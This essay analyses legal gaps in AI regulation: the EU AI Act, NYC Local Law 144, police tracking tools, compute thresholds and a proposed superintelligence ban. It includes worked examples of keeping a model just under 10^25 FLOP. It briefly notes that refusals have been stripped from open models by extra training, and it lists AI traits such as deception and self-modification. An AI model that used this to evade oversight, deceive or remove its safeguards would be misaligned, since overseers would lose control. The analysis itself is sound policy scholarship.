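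The description is accurate but incomplete, since the model has done the difficult part. If the model attaches the label "changed jobs often" more readily to people who took parental leave, the program's ranking will reflect that bias.

A more careful company could remove the model before anyone uses the product. It would run the model once over every combination of qualifications it expects to see, save the scores in a table and sell software that only looks them up, so the finished product would not learn or infer anything.

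The Commission's guidelines count against both versions. They treat building and use as two phases of one system, and an element of the definition need not be present in both. The exclusion for basic data processing covers only software that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, so it does not cover a table of scores from a trained model. Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state expressly that such wrappers remain in scope, which would be safer than relying on non-binding guidelines.

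Replacing the model with a simpler technique is therefore a better way to avoid the Act than hiding it behind a person or a program, but it can also reduce performance more. The loss would be severe for language and images but may be negligible for ranking people on a dozen numbers.

### Emotion recognition

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, limit the ban to systems that work from such data.

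Whether the EU AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions applies depends on the type of input. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary. This provision does allow employers to infer anger from what employees write. However, the ban covers inference from keystrokes, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, so employers may not infer anger from typing rhythm.

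A call centre could try to use this distinction by having software transcribe each call and then look for anger in the transcript. The transcript would lose tone of voice, but modern language models can infer a lot from words alone. A regulator might answer that the transcription and the analysis form a single system that starts from a voice recording. But turning speech into text does not in itself analyse the speaker's characteristics, so the company would have a reasonable argument.

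Some other boundaries are also hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines don't separate mood from emotion, which leaves the status of mood detection unclear. It can also be hard to tell an emotion from pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states rather than emotions. A supplier could rename its "stress" score a "fatigue" score and change nothing else. That would be closer to evasion, because the ban depends on what the system infers and the new label would be false.

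### "Real-time" identification

The Act also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. A typical system compares faces from street cameras with a database of known people. If "real-time" meant instant, police could avoid the ban by delaying the comparison a few minutes and still stop the person nearby.

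The Act's definition covers identification without a significant delay and expressly includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", so adding a short pause doesn't take a system outside it. The Act doesn't specify a number of minutes, which prevents police from designing a system to sit just beyond the limit but also leaves them uncertain where the limit is.

A system that waits until the next day to identify people falls outside the ban. The Act then classes it as high-risk, and police will need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority to use it on a suspect. This distinction is reasonable if the main concern is live surveillance of crowds, but it offers less protection to people who fear that police will use stored footage to work out who attended a demonstration. The postponement to December 2027 also covers the rules on delayed identification, so for now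 the gap is wider than the drafters planned. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

### Police tools that track bodies and clothing

Several American cities and states restrict police use of facial recognition. Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a tool called Track that follows people through footage by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including state and local police. Veritone advertises that Track works "without using biometric data", according to StateScoop. The Marshall Project (2025) concluded that most laws restricting facial recognition therefore don't cover it.

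Track only partly replaces facial recognition. Police can use it to follow someone in a red coat from one camera to the next, but it doesn't identify the person, and they may lose the person once the coat comes off. Facial recognition can identify a stranger and find the same person again a year later. If a city banned facial recognition because false matches led to wrongful arrests, the ban has removed much of that danger, though officers can still follow the wrong person. The ban has achieved less if the city wanted people to be able to move about without the police following them.

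Broader wording would only partly change the result. The EU's definition of biometric data covers physical characteristics in general, with facial images as one example, so measurements of body size could qualify but clothing could not. The EU's definition of remote identification also requires a comparison with a database of known individuals, which a tool that follows an unknown person across cameras may not make.

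Officers in some police forces get around facial recognition bans without changing the technique, by asking colleagues in another jurisdiction to run the search, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). Drafters can deal with this by banning the use of the results as well as the software. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance does so, and an officer there who acts on a neighbouring force's match breaks the rule.

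### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

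An employer can meet those conditions or avoid them with the same software. For example, an employer might rank finalists by weighting the software's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30%. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the work sample, it no longer needs an audit, and most of the rankings will stay the same. The law would still apply to an earlier stage where the score alone decides who gets an interview.

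The rules also limit the law to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and the weight of each one. The scorecard is therefore outside the law unless a computer helped to choose its criteria and points.

Few employers have published audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* had found results from five companies by September 2023, about two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

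These numbers don't show how much avoision there is. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have arranged its hiring so that a human keeps enough discretion for the law not to apply, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish their reasons.

An official audit in December 2025 gave some evidence of plain non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).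 A statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections would catch employers that don't disclose that they are covered, but an employer that has set the weight of its score at 33% would be covered again only if the rules changed.

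### Narrow terms that legislators chose

Defenders of these laws can reply that many of the gaps are policy choices, and some clearly are. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* expressly excludes systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, so an airline that installs one is doing what legislators wanted to allow. Legislators similarly excluded simple software from the definition of AI to spare companies from assessing every spreadsheet. New York's council could also reasonably decide that a score matters less when a recruiter gives more weight to other evidence.

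In 2026, legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they found that the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. They made the safety function depend on the purpose the provider intends, and explained that features for convenience or performance don't count. This gives providers some control over how their systems are classified, but the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, so a provider can't avoid it by describing a braking system as a comfort feature.

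The exclusion of written text from the emotion ban is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Recital 44* states the concern that emotion recognition has a doubtful scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Software that reads faces often faces this criticism, which applies less strongly to an email in which an employee writes that she is furious. But the recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, and an employer who monitors feelings through email benefits from the same imbalance.

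Such a choice can justify leaving ordinary text analysis unregulated, but it doesn't justify exempting every system that converts other data into text. Legislators who decided not to regulate the analysis of emails did not necessarily mean to let a call centre transcribe its employees' speech to infer their emotions. They may never have made a choice about Track. Many of the American bans date from 2019 to 2021, when the debate was about faces, and a council that never considered tracking by clothing did not choose to allow it.

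## Can developers stay below a training-compute threshold without losing capability?

The newest AI laws put their heaviest duties on the largest general-purpose models, which they identify mainly by training compute. A developer can stay below such a threshold and still keep much of a bigger model's ability, at least in mathematics and programming. It can train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each question. The EU counts part of the compute used for these methods towards its threshold. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher and define less fully what counts towards it.

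### Why legislators chose compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. The developer feeds in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and software corrects the parameters according to how well the model predicted the next token. More parameters and more tokens both require more arithmetic, which is called compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour compute because it combines both quantities in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, but they also call it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

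Another reason is that compute can be estimated before training, while a model's abilities can't be measured until the model exists. Developers reserve chips well ahead of a large training run, so they know roughly how many operations it will take. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock and colleagues (2024) add that outsiders can verify compute more easily than ability. But they warn that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to target it.

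### The current thresholds

Laws express training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The Act presumes "systemic risk", so the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
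| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California, with 72 hours to report most incidents instead of 15 days |

The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order that has since been rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold would cover the next generation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that no research shows models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations.

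The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the category of most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. Legally, a model is in the category whenever its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of its training compute. But under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if it crosses the compute threshold or heavily modifies a model already in the category. Unless the Commission adopts further criteria, a developer that stays below the threshold can wait for the Commission to classify its model.

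### A model just under the EU threshold

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

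6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 4% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Training on about 340 billion more tokens would take the model over 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. At half an H100's peak speed, the example takes 5.4 million chip-hours, or about 22 days on 10,000 H100s. The EU, unlike the US chip rules, counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit.

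The Commission allows estimates an error margin of 30%, much wider than the 4% gap in the example. A developer that honestly predicts 9.6 × 10^24 could end up using 1.25 × 10^25. It can't rely on the early estimate alone, though, because under the guidelines providers should monitor actual use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, which reduces the number of operations needed. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. This kind of engineering improvement lowers training compute whether or not the developer is trying to stay below the threshold.

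The next table applies the EU's counting rules to six changes to the 200-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the example | EU count (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Add reinforcement learning, amounting to 10% of the new total | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Replace 1 trillion of the tokens with private text from a much larger model | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Do the same, but publish that text | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
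| Let the finished model think 100 times longer per question | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Train two copies on 4.5 trillion tokens each and merge them | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Have an unrelated company train it on 2.5 trillion more tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 for the original provider | Probably not |

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a usually larger model, the teacher. Yew and colleagues expect some developers to use distillation to get most of a large model's performance from a student that stays under the EU threshold.

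DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model is good evidence that a smaller model can gain capability by training on a larger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead. The result is for mathematics, where the larger model's wrong answers are easy to filter out, and it doesn't show that a smaller model acquires the rest of a larger model's knowledge.

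Under the EU's rules, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training text, including answers it later discards, but does not have to count the compute that trained the teacher. Training a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, none of which counts towards the student. Generating 1 trillion tokens with that teacher takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to push the example over the threshold. If the developer kept only one answer in ten, generating enough text would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the threshold by itself.

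The developer could stay below the threshold in two ways. It could train the student on 6 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion, still including up to a trillion from the teacher. Total compute would then be 9.2 × 10^24, and the teacher's text might make up for the missing tokens. The developer could also publish the teacher's text. The Commission doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. However, competitors could then train on the published text too.

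### New York's repealed distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, took a more direct approach. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The teacher in the example is above New York's threshold, so the clause could have covered the student despite its much smaller training run.

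The answer would have depended on which costs counted. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the student's whole training run costs about $11 million. Generating the teacher's trillion tokens and training on them costs about $3.6 million. A developer could have argued that only the $3.6 million was the cost of distillation.

The definition had other gaps. It covered only supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This would have excluded a student model as large as its teacher, and one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher only grading its attempts. Applying the definition would also have required comparing the models' capabilities, the kind of comparison that a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

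The clause never took effect. In March 2026 New York replaced its definition with California's and dropped distillation, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data. A company that trains both the teacher and the student model still has duties because of the teacher, but it need not publish a transparency report on the student. A company that trains only the student may have no duties.

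### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Developers use it to improve reasoning after pretraining, the main training run. All three laws count its compute toward their thresholds, though the EU excludes some related work, such as training the separate model that grades the attempts.

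Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who estimated that all training after pretraining used 10 to 20% of total training compute in mid-2025, and many expected the share to grow. To reserve 20% of a budget of 10^25 operations for this later training, the developer in the example would have to cut pretraining from 8 trillion tokens to about 6.7 trillion. The resulting model might still be better, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more reasoning ability than one spent on further pretraining, even though the threshold counts both equally.

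Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the training-compute threshold in any of the three laws. The example model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 100 times as many operations, but the training compute stays at 9.6 × 10^24 operations. Longer reasoning reliably improves results on many tasks, particularly in mathematics and code.

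Generating such long answers also costs money every time someone asks a question, and about 480 million of them would use as much computing as the whole training run. That could be too expensive for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but a small group attempting a cyberattack would need far fewer answers. Developers can also split a task among many small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of cooperating small models are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

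### Splitting the training run

A developer might divide training into stages and call each result a new model. The EU's guidelines prevent this by treating all work done by the provider or on its behalf after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model. The American laws likewise add the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to that of the original run.

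Another method is to train two models separately and average their parameters. The EU adds together the compute used to train both, as the table shows. The American definitions don't mention merging, though it could count as a material modification.

Yew and colleagues also predict that developers will spread training over many devices so that they can plausibly claim not to know the total compute. That claim should rarely work for an ordinary language model, because its developer knows its parameter count and how many tokens it processed, which are the formula's only inputs. The claim is more plausible if training happens on customers' phones and the developer never sees how much data each phone used.

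### Modification by another company

The EU's cumulative count works less well if an unrelated company continues the training. That company becomes responsible as a provider only if it changes the model significantly. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

In the example, a third of the original training compute is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a second company trains the model on 2.5 trillion more tokens, it uses 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so under this test it isn't a provider. The model's total training compute is now 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. But the first company isn't responsible for the second's changes, so the presumption of systemic risk applies to neither.

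If the second company used slightly more than 3.2 × 10^24, it would become a provider and have to include the compute behind the parameters it inherited, for a total of at least 1.28 × 10^25. A single modification can therefore take the model in this example at most 28% over the threshold without making anyone responsible. The one-third test is also only indicative, and the Commission could decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly. When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach a third.

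A company that modifies a model faces a much lower limit if it doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. For a model outside the systemic-risk category, the limit falls to a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The second company could then add only about 28 billion tokens before becoming a provider. To get the larger allowance, it needs the original developer to publish its compute figures.

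New York's law may leave a similar gap at a higher compute threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with another 10^25. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Arguably neither company has done so. But "person" includes a group acting in concert, so the companies would risk being covered if they planned this together.

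### How well compute still predicts capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds comes from OpenAI's reasoning models. The small o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and code. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both only months later. OpenAI has not published the training compute of any of these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the small models reached 10^26.

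The little available information supports them on that threshold but not necessarily on the EU's. A paper by Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that could be wrong. A model of that size would need 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, several times more than any developer was known to use. It would need only 17 trillion to reach the EU's 10^25, and the Commission's list of sample models includes one trained on 36 trillion. So o1-mini could have been above the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V3 is a clearer case for the EU threshold because its developer published the figures.

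These comparisons date from 2024 and 2025 and cover only a few subjects where computers can check answers automatically. They also show small models catching up with larger ones released months earlier, rather than leading the field. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the following years to exceed any threshold in use at the time. A compute threshold can therefore still identify most of the leading models while missing cheaper ones that have nearly caught up. It will also cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

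Compute has also become harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count synthetic data, failed runs and learning that continues after release. The Commission answered some of these questions in guidelines it issued eleven days later. It excludes, for example, failed experiments with synthetic data and research that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans". If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, it is unclear from that phrase whether the first system's work counts.

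### Triggers based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Such a trigger would close most of the routes described above to large developers. A large developer would have duties whether it spent its money on pretraining, distillation or longer reasoning, and regulators would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could also address risks that don't come from any single model, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a secret training method. The trigger would not cover start-ups. Spending at the leading companies also changes more slowly than their technology, so legislators would need to revise the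 threshold less often.

Companies could get around the sample clause by splitting. An owner could divide $1.2 billion of research between two subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. The clause refers to "an individual or entity" and does not add subsidiaries together. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such structures in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They also think a split would be obvious, since only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

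Legislators can deal with the simplest version in advance. California and New York both count the revenue of affiliates, which New York defines as companies under common control. An early print of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, would also have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if related companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability. None of these provisions would cover two companies with different owners that cooperate by contract, unless a court found that they were acting in concert.

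Whether a law measures revenue or spending also affects which developers it covers. New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended version reserves its main duties for large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent it all on training before selling anything would have been covered by the original law but would not have the main duties under the amended one. It would still have to publish basic transparency reports if its model passed 10^26 operations, but the act's penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

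A spending trigger also misses capable models from small companies. An outside company could train the 200-billion-parameter student for about $11 million in computing, far below $1 billion. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies would need special oversight even then, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

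### Elements of a frontier-model definition

Bullock and colleagues weigh five elements that legislators could use to define a frontier model. The last column applies each to the example.

| Element | Main advantage | Main weakness | The 200-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs, such as compute, parameters or data | Developers can estimate them before training | Efficient methods produce capable models below the threshold | Outside, at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
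| Capabilities | They don't depend on the training method | They are hard to measure, especially before training ends | Inside if it performs well enough |
| Risk | The law can leave out capable but harmless models | Risk is even harder to measure than capability | Depends on safety tests |
| Novelty (the paper's "epistemic" element) | The law concentrates on models that nobody understands yet | Someone has to decide when a model is familiar | Outside once regulators know similar models well |
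| Deployment, such as the number of users | It reflects how far a failure could spread | It reveals little about danger by itself | Inside if enough people use it |

Technical inputs can include the type of training data. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The novelty element has a precedent in American chemicals law. Regulators keep a list of known substances and treat any other substance as new.

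The May version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The second test could have covered an efficient model trained with fewer operations. The final version replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. A developer could then have avoided coverage by getting below either figure, as with the 2022 chip rule, and falling computing prices would eventually have made it easier to get below the cost figure.

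## Can a law define a capability by what a system can do?

Legislators who distrust training compute as a measure of capability can write the capability itself into the law. Developers then can't avoid the law through distillation or longer reasoning, because only the model's abilities count. The EU has such a definition in force, President Biden's 2023 executive order had one until his successor rescinded the order, and a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would use one to ban superintelligent AI. The hard part is proving that a model has the capability, because someone has to choose a test, and that choice can determine whether the law covers the model.

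### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have these capabilities, but this only means that the Commission need not prove it for each one.

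Legislators don't have to revise the comparison as models improve, because the leading models it refers to change too. But it measures a model's rank, which is a poor guide to danger. If a model released this year can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, it will still be able to in two years, when it may no longer match the leading models. The Act doesn't specify how close to the best a model has to come, or whether to compare it with the leading models at its release or with later ones.

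The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria, which Bullock and colleagues describe as a mixture of technical inputs, test results and other considerations. Three concern how the developer built the model: its parameters, data and training compute. A fourth is the kinds of input and output the model handles, and two more concern how many businesses and people use it. Only the remaining criterion is directly about ability, covering benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

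The Act sets no weights for these criteria, which makes them hard to design around. The Commission could use test results to designate the 200-billion-parameter model trained just below the compute threshold, and the developer could not prevent this by cutting its training run a little further. The Commission can also designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most capable models, so a weaker model with very many users might qualify.

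This is less predictable for developers, who can calculate a model's compute before training it but not how the Commission will weigh seven criteria afterwards. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider, at the earliest six months after the designation.

### Dangerous tasks in the 2023 executive order

The 2023 executive order, by contrast, defined dangerous models by the specific tasks they could perform, regardless of what other models could do. It covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

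Its drafters also anticipated that a developer could train a model to refuse requests about weapons, so that it would fail a simple test of whether it helps. The order therefore covered any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, even if it was released with safeguards against misuse. That was sensible, because researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from downloadable models with a small amount of extra training.

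However, the same definition required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, so a 5-billion-parameter model that could do everything on the list fell outside it. The order also based its reporting duties on technical conditions rather than the list of tasks. They applied to models above a compute threshold until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions. A company could tell whether it had used 10^26 operations, but nobody had settled what counted as a high level of performance at making weapons.

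### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It hasn't become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways.

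The first compares a system with people. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a wide range of fields or tasks. The bill no longer included "match" when it was introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognition across domains. The change matters because a model as good as people at most tasks would have met the earlier definition. The result still depends heavily on which people the tester picks. Many current models would beat an ordinary adult on a wide range of written tasks, but the best specialist in each field would be much harder to beat.

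The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary's version included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The definition describes a capability, but nobody can test for it conclusively, so a regulator would have to infer it from other evidence.

The bill supplies that something else in a list of warning signs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence counts as a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill names six, including the capacity to:

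- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. Its penalties reach 20 years in prison in some cases and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

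The bill would separately impose a temporary pause on work on "advanced" systems, which it defines by form. Its official summary describes them as systems trained using at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

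Reason objects that the list of precursors would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is a press release from the bill's sponsors, which described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but the bill also covers a system that merely automates it.

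The sponsors have given only a partial answer. At the launch, two months before Reason's article, Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was enthusiastic about AI's potential in medicine. His assurance may hold for a small model that reads X-rays, but it doesn't cover the large general-purpose models that Reason was writing about.

The sponsors could also reply that they mean to stop those models, since the pause at 10^25 operations would cover most of them anyway. But the ban on precursors would continue after the pause ended. Any model advanced enough to need a charter could well have one of the forbidden traits, which would leave the department with few models to charter.

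Some of the traits are also easy to meet. A chatbot that can bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, and a programming assistant that rewrites its own instruction file arguably modifies its own functions. The drafters presumably had more serious behaviour in mind, but the bill sets no minimum level of skill or success rate that would exclude these cases. In November, Casar spoke of a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

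### Acting before the harm

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who moved into AI safety, made a more careful case for banning precursors a year earlier in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). She was responding to campaigners who want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. Some of them define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernandez replies that a ban defined by its outcome can't apply until the outcome has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

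The campaigners' wording, "could lead to extinction", describes a risk, so a court could in principle find that risk before any harm occurred. But the court would need to know which features of a system create the risk, and the wording doesn't specify them. A developer would say that its model couldn't lead to extinction, and nobody could prove otherwise in time.

Hernandez points to existing European laws. The EU's data protection regulation allows fines for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product despite having taken all possible care. She wants the same strict liability to apply to dangerous AI abilities before anyone uses them.

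Lawyers might answer that courts already handle fuzzy concepts such as intent well. Hernandez accepts this for ordinary crimes, because society survives if a court confuses murder with manslaughter. Such crimes also carry prison sentences, which discourage people from testing the boundary. She expects an AGI ban to follow the EU AI Act instead, with fines that a rich company could treat as a business expense, as multinationals treat the cost of tax planning.

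Her description of the EU model is partly right. The Act prohibits selling, supplying and using the banned systems, but a company can still build one internally. She overstates the delay when she writes that the ban applies only once harm has become measurable, because selling a banned emotion recognition system is illegal before it has hurt anyone. The September 2026 bill went further than she had predicted, since it would ban development and send people to prison.

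### Nuclear thresholds as a model

Hernandez uses nuclear weapons controls as an example of precision. No treaty bans "whatever weapons might end humanity", and governments and inspectors instead work with specific figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She suggests looking for similar thresholds in AI, and gives as examples autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new computers unaided), large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

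Her examples are less like bans than she suggests. The plutonium and uranium figures are rough amounts from which someone could make a bomb, and international inspectors use them to plan their checks. The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is an export-control arrangement between governments rather than a treaty.

A more serious difficulty is that plutonium is an input that an inspector can weigh. In the terms used for AI laws, a limit in kilograms is form-based, so the nuclear precedent supports limits on chips and compute at least as well as limits on deception. Hernandez doesn't want regulators to fall back on compute, because she expects companies to train models in ways that avoid the threshold. Fissile material works better as a threshold mainly because it has no easy substitute, while DeepSeek and others keep finding substitutes for compute.

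The missile figure is closer to what she needs because it describes what a rocket can do, whatever its fuel or engine. Under the arrangement's rules, officials have to consider the longest range the design allows with full tanks, ignore any operating restrictions, and take into account that a rocket can trade payload for range. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rules by showing that it only ever flew the rocket 250 kilometres. But engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its design, and nobody can yet calculate from a model's parameters whether it could copy itself to another computer.

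### Where to draw the line

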